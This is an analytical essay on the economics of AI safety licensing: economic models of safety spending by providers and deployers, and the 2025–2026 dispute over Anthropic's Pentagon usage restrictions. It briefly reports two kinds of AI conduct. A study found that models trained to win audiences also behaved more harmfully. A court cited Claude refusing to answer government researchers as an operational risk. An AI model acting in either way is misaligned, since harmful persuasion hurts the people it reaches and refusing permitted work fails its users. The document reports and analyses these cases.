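A provider would probably do better to publish its contracts than to hold open talks with its deployers. Publishing would let it show each deployer that its rivals had strict licences, and it could still make take-it-or-leave-it offers. In the 2001 experiment, public contracts raised the supplier's profit by about 4 points, though that could have been due to chance. In the 2017 experiment, open talks lowered it by about 3 points. The two experiments used different subjects and treatments, so this comparison is only suggestive.

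A provider with thousands of deployers couldn't hold open talks with all of them, and competition law may limit meetings at which rival deployers discuss their terms. Moellers and colleagues suggest that public announcements might have a similar effect to open talks, and a published usage policy is one such announcement. But the experiment didn't test public announcements that buyers couldn't answer. Suppliers tended to offer fewer units when buyers wrote more messages, so the buyers' replies may have been part of why open talks worked.

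The promises in the laboratory were unusually easy to keep. A supplier had to honour "one unit each" for about a minute, while a provider has to enforce a licence for months or years as new requests for exceptions arrive. Suppliers also had little to gain from breaking the promise, because secretly selling one buyer a second unit added only 10 points (25 euro cents) to what the supplier and that buyer could share. A contract worth millions might tempt people who wouldn't lie for that amount.

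A company can also divide responsibility among several people. The salesperson who assures a deployer that everyone has strict terms may not be the executive who later approves an exception, so neither has to lie. If companies leave such negotiations to AI agents, the human dislike of lying may matter even less.

The real firms would have some advantages too. Most of them deal with each other repeatedly, while the computer in the experiment reshuffled the groups after every round. They can also write a promise from the talks into an enforceable contract.

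### Consumers and outsiders

The firms' restraint left consumers worse off. Consumer surplus, the difference between what consumers were willing to pay and what they paid, was 39.7 without talks and 17.1 with open talks. Consumers gain only 10 when two units are on the market, compared with 86 when there are four. Moellers and colleagues therefore treat open talks between a supplier and competing buyers as a possible concern for competition authorities.

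Adding consumer surplus to industry profit gives a total of 108.0 without talks, 116.6 with private talks, 110.0 with a choice and 106.6 with open talks. The total is highest with private talks because buyers refused fewer offers while suppliers still sold more than the firms' ideal quantity. The total is slightly lower with open talks than without talks, even though the firms earned much more.

Keeping safeguards strict may instead protect outsiders, so the laboratory's welfare figures can't be applied to AI licences.

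But open talks would include only the provider and its deployers. If loose licences benefit all of them and harm only outsiders, as in one of the earlier examples, open talks would help them agree to drop the safeguards.

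## Economic models of safety spending by providers and deployers

The provider's commitment problem in the licensing example arises because a deployer with looser safeguards takes customers from its rival. That assumption may be wrong for many products. A travel agency can lose money and goodwill if its chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, so it may want a safer model than its competitors have. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which every deployer is in this position.

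### Tsoy's model of the supply chain

One provider serves several competing deployers. Each party foresees what the others will do later and maximises its own profit, in four stages:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. It bargains with each deployer separately over an access fee, by the Nash-in-Nash rule used to explain the Düsseldorf results.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training of its own to add.
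4. The deployers choose how much to produce, and the market sets the prices.

Using the model lowers a deployer's production costs, but it also leads to accidents, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, that cost the deployer its reputation or a fine. The provider pays nothing for accidents in the basic version. A deployer's cost per unit of output is

*a* + *b*/*K*^*β*,

where *K* is the amount of safety data behind the deployer's version of the model. The term *a* is the cost that would remain if the training were perfect, *b* is the size of the part that training can reduce, and *β* sets how quickly more data reduces it. Tsoy takes this shape from scaling laws, the regular patterns by which a model's errors fall as its training data grows.

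If a deployer adds *k* units of data and the provider supplies *x* units, then *K* = *k* + *x*^*ρ*. The exponent *ρ* is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data fits a deployer's task less well than the deployer's own data does. The provider's data helps all deployers, but data added by one deployer does not help the others.

### A case with two deployers

Tsoy solves the model in general formulas, which this example illustrates with invented numbers. Two deployers sell products that are moderate substitutes (*γ* = 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). The provider and each deployer have equal bargaining power, the fee is a flat subscription, *β* is 1 and *ρ* is 0.5. Accidents cost each deployer 375/*K* directly, and each unit of its own safety data costs it 4.

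A deployer's profit falls by slightly more than the direct cost, because it also loses sales to its rival when its costs rise. The firms' combined loss is smaller, since the rival gains those sales. The table gives Tsoy's multiplier for each case, where *n* is the number of deployers.

| Whose gains count | Multiplier on the direct cost | Loss from accidents | Best *K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deployer | 2(2 + *γ*(*n* − 2)) / [(2 − *γ*)(2 + *γ*(*n* − 1))] = 1.07 | 400/*K* | 10.0 |
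| All the firms | 2 / (2 + *γ*(*n* − 1)) = 0.80 | 300/*K* | 8.7 |
| All the firms and their consumers | (3 + *γ*(*n* − 1)) / (2 + *γ*(*n* − 1)) = 1.40 | 525/*K* | 11.5 |

Each deployer minimises 400/*K* + 4*K*, so it aims for a *K* of 10. That is about 15% above the level that maximises the industry's profit and about 13% below the level that maximises what Tsoy calls market welfare, the sum of firms' profits and consumers' gains from buying the product.

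The deployers spend more on safety than is best for the industry as a whole, because a quarter of what each gains from fewer accidents comes at its rival's expense. Competition for customers led to looser safeguards in the licensing example, but here it makes each deployer spend more on safety, because the safer deployer has lower costs and can sell more.

Market welfare leaves out harm to consumers that the firms don't pay for, which Tsoy adds in an extension. If that harm is as large as the deployers' own direct cost and training reduces it at the same rate, the best *K* rises to 15, and the deployers' 10 is a third too low. The best *K* can also fall if training can't remove most of the harm, because a safer model lowers costs, people use it more, and total harm may rise.

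### Why the provider may spend too little

Suppose a unit of data costs the provider 1 and each deployer 4. With *ρ* at 0.5, *x* units from the provider replace √*x* units of each deployer's data, which saves each deployer 4√*x* and the two together 8√*x*. With equal bargaining power, the provider receives half of this total saving through higher fees.

The provider therefore maximises 4√*x* − *x* and chooses 4 units. The industry as a whole would want it to maximise 8√*x* − *x*, which gives 16 units. (The model's baseline safety counts as the first unit and costs nothing.)

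| | Provider supplies | Each deployer adds | *K* | Provider's cost | Deployers' cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own choice | 4 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 64 | 67 |
| Cheapest for the industry | 16 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 48 | 63 |

The provider supplies a quarter of the safety that would be best for the industry. The deployers make up the difference, so the final products are just as safe, but that safety is more expensive. If the provider charged per token instead of by subscription, it would supply about 3.5 units, because a per-token fee also discourages deployers from using the model.

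Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem. Raising safety spending from 4 units to 16 would cost the provider 12 and earn it 8 in extra fees, a loss of 4. Each deployer would save 8 and pay 4 more in fees, a gain of 4. The deployers could afford to cover the provider's loss, but the bargaining doesn't lead them to do so, because each negotiates its fee alone after the provider has spent the money. Even if the provider and one deployer planned the spending together, they would stop at 9 units because they would ignore the other deployer's savings.

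Joint talks between the provider and both deployers could close that gap. But deployers that could agree on the provider's spending might also agree to stop competing on safety. They would then lower *K* from 10 to 8.7, and their products would be less safe than without the talks.

The provider can spend more than the industry would like. With eight deployers in the same market, each one sells less and its target for *K* falls from 10 to 7.2. Because its data now serves eight customers, the provider supplies about 55 units, enough for a *K* of 7.4, and the deployers add nothing. The industry would prefer about 52 units, and the market-welfare optimum is about 87. More competition among deployers makes the final products less safe, even though each deployer's target is now slightly above the market-welfare optimum.

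### What the model assumes about safety

Tsoy's most important assumption for the question of loose licences is that more safety spending never makes the AI model less useful. Tsoy assumes that firms already know which balance of safety and usefulness minimises their costs, and that more data only helps the trained AI model get closer to that balance. A deployer of a flirtatious companion chatbot could choose a very permissive balance and then spend heavily on reaching it precisely. In Tsoy's economic model, this spending would count as safety investment, although the deployer might also pay the provider to switch off a filter.

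The result doesn't contradict the theory of secret deals, because it concerns how carefully firms train a model towards a chosen balance, while a loose licence changes the balance itself. When the extra training prevents errors that nobody wants, such as an invented refund policy, no deployer would pay for an exemption from it.

The model also leaves out the shared reputation in the licensing example. If accidents at one deployer also damaged its rival's reputation, the deployer would ignore that damage when choosing its spending. With two deployers, it would spend less than the industry optimum if the damage to the rival exceeded 100/*K*, a quarter of the deployer's own loss.

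Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and analyzes only smaller errors that scaling laws can describe. A deployer can't pay for an accident that costs more than it owns, so the threat of such a loss gives it too little reason to take care. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which deals with developers racing under a common hazard, treats as familiar the mechanism by which competition leads developers to underinvest in safety.

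Tsoy makes other simplifying assumptions about the market. Deployers are alike, access to the AI model never lets one of them drive the others out, and any regulation is perfectly enforced. Rival providers or downloadable models give deployers a better alternative, but in Tsoy's extension with several providers this only lowers fees and leaves safety spending unchanged. A rival provider also can't undermine a promise by offering loose terms, because no deployer in Tsoy's market wants a looser model.

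### Fine-tuning games and a rule that backfires

Older models are less reassuring about how a provider and a deployer share the work. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) describes a "generalist" that builds a model and a "specialist" that adapts it to one field. The two first agree how to split the revenue. The generalist then brings the model to some level of performance, and the specialist decides whether to improve it further. In the results, specialists fall into three types. Contributors improve the model before selling it, free-riders sell it as it is, and abstainers refuse the deal.

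Each party pays the full cost of its own work but receives only part of the revenue, so both do less than would be best for them jointly. A party that can dictate the split may therefore gain by leaving some revenue to the other. If improvements cost the specialist half as much as the generalist and costs rise with the square of the effort, a generalist with this power would take only two-thirds of the revenue. Leaving the other third to the specialist encourages it to work harder, which raises revenue by enough to make up for the generalist's smaller share.

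That model concerned performance, and its specialists worked in separate fields without competing. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, extended it to safety and added a regulator that sets a minimum safety level. They found that a weak minimum imposed only on the deployer can make the final product less safe.

In the simplest version of the model, revenue equals the final safety level, and the provider and deployer each pay the square of the safety they add. If they split the revenue equally and face no regulation, the provider adds 0.25 and the deployer adds another 0.25, for a safety level of 0.50. Each receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

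Now suppose the regulator requires the deployer's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below its current 0.50. The provider can then add nothing and leave the deployer to supply the whole 0.49. The deployer's half of the revenue is 0.245 and its cost is 0.240, so it slightly prefers this to leaving the market. The provider earns 0.245 without spending anything, and safety falls to 0.49.

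With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect, and one near the bottom of that range cuts safety by almost a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the provider still earns more by contributing as before.

In the paper's worked case, the parties can also renegotiate the split to maximise their total payoff once they know about the rule. The provider's share then rises to about 88% and its payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.370, while the deployer's payoff is zero. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with these costs, for every fixed split that gives both parties a share, there is some weak minimum that backfires. The range of harmful rules is wider when the provider's share is larger.

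A rule that binds both parties can help them both. If the provider must bring the product's safety to 0.50 and the deployer must raise it to 1.00, each keeps 0.25 instead of 0.1875, and the product is twice as safe. An informal agreement would be unreliable because, once the provider had done its part, the deployer would earn more by adding 0.25 than by adding the 0.50 it had promised. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a commitment device that firms might ask for, and even pay for. The rule in their model protects each party from the other doing too little on safety, but a deployer facing secret deals needs protection from what the provider sells to someone else.

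### Why the same rule is harmless in Tsoy's model

In Tsoy's market, a minimum below the deployers' own target doesn't change anyone's spending. If the target is 10, a rule requiring a *K* of at least 9.8 would leave the provider at 4 units and each deployer at 8.

Tsoy attributes the difference to the quadratic costs in the 2025 paper and to its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The deployer's response when the provider cuts back on safety matters most. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated deployer adds the same 0.25 whatever it receives, so a cut by the provider lowers both the safety of the final product and the provider's own revenue. The rule removes that loss by forcing the deployer to make up the shortfall. Tsoy's deployers do this without a rule because they aim for a fixed total, so a weak rule gives the provider no new opportunity to cut back.

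It also matters when the parties agree on payment. In Laufer and colleagues' model, they fix the revenue split before anyone invests, and the provider keeps its full share even when the deployer has to do all the work. In Tsoy's model, they settle the fee after the provider has invested. A provider that leaves more work to its deployers receives lower fees, and in the case above it bears half of the cost it shifts to them. If the parties settled the fee first, a provider on a flat subscription would have almost no reason to invest, but the deployers would still bring *K* up to 10.

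A deployer with its own data and engineers, and a clear target for errors, probably behaves more like the deployer in Tsoy's model. A small firm that reaches the model only through an API can add a filter or a human reviewer but can't easily replace missing safety training. Such a firm is closer to the deployer in the backfiring model, and a provider that expects it to carry the legal duty may do less safety work itself.

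Other models in this family cover rules on openness. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) found that the AI model's baseline performance determines whether a higher penalty or a stricter definition of "open" has more effect on the provider's release decision. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes competition between specialists and, according to Laufer and colleagues, found that openness can backfire too. Neither paper examines whether a provider will keep the same safeguards for all its deployers.

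### When deployers want stricter safeguards

The loose and strict cases fit into one expression. The provider and a deployer's joint gain from a loose licence was *s* − *h*/*n*, the business taken from rivals less the deployer's part of the shared loss. Let *c* be the extra accident costs, such as fines and compensation, that fall on either of the two. The gain is then

*s* − *h*/*n* − *c*

or 13 − *c* in the licensing example.

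If customers punish looseness, *s* is negative. At *s* = −10, the gain from looseness is −22 even without accident costs, so deployers will want stricter terms than their rivals have. The provider then doesn't need a credible promise to refuse exceptions, because deployers won't ask for any. If customers reward looseness, the outcome depends on *c*. Suppose each loose licence causes 30 of harm to outsiders, as in an earlier variant. The temptation disappears once the deployer and the provider together have to pay for more than about 43% of that harm. If the victims bear all of it, the gain from looseness remains 13.

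It may matter less which of the two firms pays for accidents. Tsoy finds that dividing existing accident costs between provider and deployer changes only the fees, provided that they also bargain over the deployer's safety spending. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), by contrast, uses the economics of accident law to argue that any party that could reduce the harm but bears none of the loss will tend to invest too little. The two views are compatible because fees can shift the loss from one firm to the other only if each can see and bargain over the other's precautions, and a deployer often can't see the provider's.

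Putting more of the cost on deployers can have uneven effects. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models doctors who become liable when they rely on an AI tool that works less well for disadvantaged patients. As liability rises, doctors may at first use the tool less for those patients. The AI company improves the tool's accuracy for them only once liability passes a threshold.

There is little direct evidence on whether customers reward looseness. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained language models to win over audiences in simulated sales, elections and social media. As the models did better with audiences, they also behaved more harmfully, which suggests a positive *s* where a product's success depends on persuading or entertaining people. But simulated audiences, unlike real customers, can't sue, complain to a regulator or cancel a contract after a scandal.

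Studies show that users dislike refusals, but a deployer can reduce that dislike without removing a safeguard. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that adding an explanation to infrequent refusals raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, though users were still slightly happier overall when the system never refused. The system in that study refused because it was unable to answer, so the results are weak evidence about safety refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of safety guardrails, found that the way a model responded explained about 22% of the variation in users' ethical judgements, while the user's intent explained almost none. A deployer might therefore get some of the business it hopes to gain from a loose licence by making refusals politer.

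The case is clearer for accident costs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that much of the potential harm falls on third parties. Its example is sexual images made without consent, which harm the people depicted rather than the firms. For a deployer that sells a tool for making such images, *s* is positive because paying customers want fewer restrictions, and *c* is small because the victims never dealt with the deployer. A hospital that licenses the same model to summarise patient records is likely to pay for its own errors, so it may demand tighter safeguards than the provider offers.

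## The Pentagon contracts of 2025 and 2026

A deployer that wants looser terms can usually offer a provider only money. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, could also threaten to shut a provider out of government work. In early 2026 it made this threat against Anthropic, which had refused to drop two usage restrictions, and signed new agreements with Anthropic's competitors.

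### The contracts of July 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for prototypes of military AI tools. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, which the news site obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Much of the wording is the same for all four companies. Each promised access to its best models, forecasts of the risks from future models, and advice on the Pentagon's AI strategy. In return, each company could receive test data and briefings on military operations.

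Anthropic's restrictions came from its usage policy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes them in detail in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ruling of 27 August in a lawsuit that Anthropic later brought. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through partner companies' platforms. Those partners agreed to a policy with fewer restrictions than the one for commercial customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

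Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either ban. It couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it couldn't alter or switch off a model after delivery. A monitoring program gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the program couldn't block anything. Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike on the first day of the Iran war, and he said he didn't know, according to The Intercept.

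### "Any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

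On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, extended the demand to every supplier in a memorandum instructing officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into any Pentagon contract for AI services. The memorandum served as a commitment by the buyer, because a negotiator under a standing instruction can refuse a concession more easily than one with discretion. A concession to Anthropic would also now give every other supplier a reason to ask for the same.

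Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, exchanged emails and draft wording from December to early March. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that mistakes could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI enabled surveillance that existing law did not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

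Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The Pentagon was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

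Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following day Michael sent Amodei another draft and wrote that they were "very close".

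### What the competing suppliers agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. The next day it published part of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and on 2 March it announced additions. Google and xAI also agreed to let the Pentagon use their tools on classified networks. The German broadcaster DW reported that by May the Pentagon had agreements with seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX (xAI's owner) and the start-up Reflection. Some of these were not yet formal contracts, according to the Miami Herald.

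The Commercial Dispatch, a Mississippi newspaper, described the terms of one of the May agreements, citing a source who did not name the company. The table compares those terms with the better-documented ones.

| Terms | What they forbid | Who judges a particular use | Must the supplier adjust its safeguards on request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work | Mass surveillance of Americans, lethal autonomous warfare and some other uses | Anthropic wrote the rules but couldn't see individual uses | The court's statement of facts mentions no such duty |
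| The "any lawful use" clause | Only what the law forbids | The Pentagon, subject to the courts | The clause as quoted in court doesn't cover this |
| OpenAI's agreement, with the March additions | Directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control; intentional surveillance of Americans; some other high-stakes decisions | The published text names nobody; OpenAI says it could terminate the contract after a violation | OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safeguards |
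| One company's agreement of May 2026 | Autonomous or semi-autonomous missions without human oversight; uses that conflict with constitutional rights or civil liberties | Not public | Not public |

The equivalent terms for Google and xAI are missing because the government had not yet released their classified-network contracts when The Intercept published its documents in September.

OpenAI's agreement allows the Pentagon to use its models for "all lawful purposes", close to the wording that Anthropic refused. Most of the agreement's limits depend on existing rules. The limit on weapons, for example, applies only where a law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes wouldn't loosen it. But the published passages date only one policy,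 a 2023 directive that requires testing of autonomous systems. OpenAI's answer therefore depends on how the parties interpret the undated references, or on wording that it hasn't published.

The March additions are stricter. They prohibit deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources, and OpenAI says that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use its services. But they cover only intentional surveillance, and one of Amodei's worries was that Claude would collect more than its user intended.

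The Pentagon also seems to have wanted OpenAI's models to refuse less often. The Intercept received two documents in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise refusals. The Pentagon and OpenAI both said these were drafts released by mistake, and that the final contract contains no such provision. An amended contract dated 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it. None of the released documents for Google or xAI has such a section.

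### OpenAI's request for equal terms

OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI laboratory. OpenAI says it made this request as part of the deal and also asked the government to try to settle its own dispute with Anthropic. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk.

OpenAI's request resembles a nondiscrimination clause, except that a supplier was asking for equal treatment of its competitors. OpenAI said it wanted to calm relations between the government and the laboratories. It also had a commercial reason to ask, since a rival that accepted fewer restrictions could take some of its military work.

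There is no public evidence that the Pentagon accepted the request as an obligation. It negotiated with Anthropic for a few more days but then designated the company and left it out of the May agreements. The human-oversight wording in one of those agreements resembles assurances that OpenAI says it obtained, so at least one other supplier may have received similar terms. OpenAI had announced its deal by the time the public learned of the request, and it didn't say that its participation depended on the Pentagon's answer.

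### Two designations in two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair procedure and misapplied a statute about sabotage by an "adversary". By then the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could get into a deployed model through a back door. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies.

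The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers risks from "any person", not just an adversary. The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend that designation in April and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority didn't require bad intent. It was enough that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude might refuse to work during an operation and cost lives. The dissenting judge thought the Act requires malicious intent.

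The majority relied on two incidents that Lin had apparently found unimportant. In one, Claude refused to answer researchers at a government agency. According to Lin, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. In the other, Anthropic had supposedly objected to a military operation. Lin found only that an unnamed executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation and that Amodei later confirmed Anthropic had no objection.

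The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic for its public statements and hadn't shown that it would have done the same over the contract dispute alone. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the D.C. Circuit majority found the government acted because Anthropic refused a specific contract term. If Lin is right, a provider that refuses a term risks losing the contract, but the government may not punish it for explaining its refusal in public. On the D.C. Circuit's view, the refusal itself can justify excluding the provider from other companies' Pentagon contracts.

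On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling (2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*), but the National Law Review later reported no further action in that case and said contractors should treat the surviving designation as in force (*D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

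### Several providers and one buyer

In the standard theory, one supplier sells to several competing buyers. For the Pentagon contracts, several suppliers competed for one buyer, and a supplier that kept its restrictions could lose the business to another.

Suppose two providers with equally good models compete for one contract. The buyer has fixed the price, so the contract is worth 60 to whoever wins it. The buyer chooses the provider with fewer restrictions and tosses a coin if their terms are the same. A provider that wins with loose terms also incurs a loss, for example because employees leave or its owners think the use is wrong. The table gives each provider's expected profit, using invented numbers.

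| Cost of loose terms to the winner | Rival strict: stay strict | Rival strict: loosen | Rival loose: stay strict | Rival loose: loosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30 | 35 | 0 | 17.5 |
| 40 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 70 | 30 | −10 | 0 | −5 |

At a cost of 25, each provider loosens its terms whatever it expects the other to do. Each ends up with 17.5, but would have had 30 if both had stayed strict. At a cost of 40, each provider does whatever it expects its rival to do. At a cost of 70, a provider stays strict regardless, and loses the contract if its rival loosens.

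Publishing the contracts doesn't help much here, although it solved the problem in the simplest version of the standard theory, because the buyer wants each provider to know that the others have accepted looser terms. Hegseth used those terms as an argument when he told Amodei about the other vendors. Equal terms for all providers would help in the middle case, where each provider will keep a restriction if it believes its rivals will. But the buyer has little reason to agree to equal terms, because it benefits from the competition.

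The Pentagon could also have bought from strict and loose providers at the same time, using Claude for intelligence analysis and another model for weapons. Michael said in May that relying on only one company would have been irresponsible. If the Pentagon bought from both, a strict provider in the example would keep part of the 60 and have less reason to loosen its terms. The January memorandum worked against such a split by making the same clause a condition of every contract.

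Competition may not have made OpenAI's terms looser overall. OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. But competition clearly gave the Pentagon other suppliers that would accept a general permission for lawful uses. Those suppliers also had objections to consider. In the week of the May agreements, according to the Miami Herald, hundreds of Google employees urged their chief executive to refuse classified work because they might never learn of harmful uses.

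### Reopening a signed contract

Anthropic's $200 million agreement was for two years, but within months the Pentagon was asking for different terms. In Do and Miklós-Thal's model, a supplier reopens its deal with one buyer at the expense of another. Here the buyer reopened the terms, which it could do because it had more business to offer. The blogger Zvi points out in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic was happy to continue under the existing contract. That contract gave Anthropic grounds to refuse a change but didn't require the Pentagon to buy anything else.

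Each renewal of a short licence gives a powerful customer another chance to demand an exception, which weakens the case for using short licences to reassure other deployers. A provider might therefore prefer a longer contract with a customer like the Pentagon than with an ordinary deployer.

Renegotiation can also add restrictions. OpenAI and the Pentagon tightened the surveillance wording two days after OpenAI published its contract language. Publication may have helped by letting outsiders compare the wording with OpenAI's description of it. OpenAI itself said only that it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible.

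A public buyer is also easier to investigate than a private one. A rival deployer has no equivalent of a Freedom of Information lawsuit to obtain a bank's contract with OpenAI. But the lawsuit came after the parties had signed, and the government could still redact the section on oversight. A supplier that wants to know whether its competitors have kept their restrictions will probably see the contracts too late and without the most important clauses.

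### What the refusal cost Anthropic

The contract was worth at most $200 million. The designation put much more revenue at risk, because other companies use Claude in their government work. Anthropic told the court that if the full measures stood, it could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that its 2026 revenue could fall by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the contract's maximum value. More than a hundred business customers asked about the measures, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The March injunction limited the losses, and this account comes from Anthropic, which had reason to stress the damage in its lawsuit.

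In the example, a provider whose rival has loose terms earns nothing if it stays strict. If refusing also costs it 100 in other business, it will stay strict only if it values the restriction at more than 260, compared with 60 without this penalty. The threat could therefore persuade a provider to loosen its terms even if it would have been willing to give up the contract.

Seventeen former national security officials made a similar argument to the D.C. Circuit in October. In a brief quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they wrote that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if a safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. This slightly overstates the problem, since Anthropic kept its two restrictions. But a smaller company might not have survived the loss of business, and other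 providers have now seen what can happen to a company that refuses.

Anthropic was in a stronger position because the government still wanted its technology. In April it announced Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities. News reports around that time described the National Security Agency and NASA starting to use it, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. A provider with a clearly better model can keep a restriction that would lose an ordinary provider the customer, but only while its lead lasts. The Pentagon, meanwhile, continued to replace Claude and had completed about two-thirds of the move by June, according to MeriTalk.

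Anthropic's refusal should make its promises more credible to other deployers, because a company that didn't value the two restrictions would have accepted the clause. But the refusal is evidence only about those two. Anthropic had already given the Pentagon permissions that commercial customers didn't have, and it agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions during the talks. Other deployers can learn little from the dispute about whether Anthropic would keep a rule against, say, unreviewed loan decisions.

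### Who should set the limits

The government's case rests on democratic authority. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove a supplier's management. A private restriction may also be vague, and soldiers can't wait for a company to interpret it during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses once the military depends on that supplier.

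Michael, who gave the Pentagon's account of the talks, said that in December Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. Anthropic was offering to be flexible, but Michael saw this as asking for an approval role in military operations. A complete ban would have been stricter, but a government may find a fixed limit easier to accept than exceptions the provider must decide case by case.

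Amodei replied that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Anthropic was declining to sell its product for two uses, and the Pentagon could buy another company's. This answer is convincing when the buyer can switch easily, but less so when the model is already part of classified systems and takes months to replace. Anthropic had, however, offered to help with the transition.

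Anthropic's two restrictions also need different justifications. A manufacturer is well placed to warn that its product isn't reliable enough for a weapon, and the Pentagon's own directive requires testing for the same reason. The surveillance ban depends more on a political judgment that the law permits too much now that AI can analyse personal data on a large scale. Anthropic may be right about the law, but the government has a stronger claim here that Congress should decide. But until Congress acts, a supplier that thinks a lawful use is wrong can only refuse to take part, and the government's argument doesn't justify punishing the supplier for that beyond ending the contract.

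OpenAI argues that technical safeguards protect its limits better than a usage policy. It runs the model in the cloud, operates and updates its own classifiers (programs that check how people use the model), and has engineers with security clearances working with the Pentagon. The classifiers can work even if nobody at the Pentagon reports a violation. OpenAI criticises other laboratories for weakening their safeguards and relying mainly on policies. That criticism fits Anthropic's arrangement quite well, since Anthropic couldn't see whether the Pentagon was obeying its policy.

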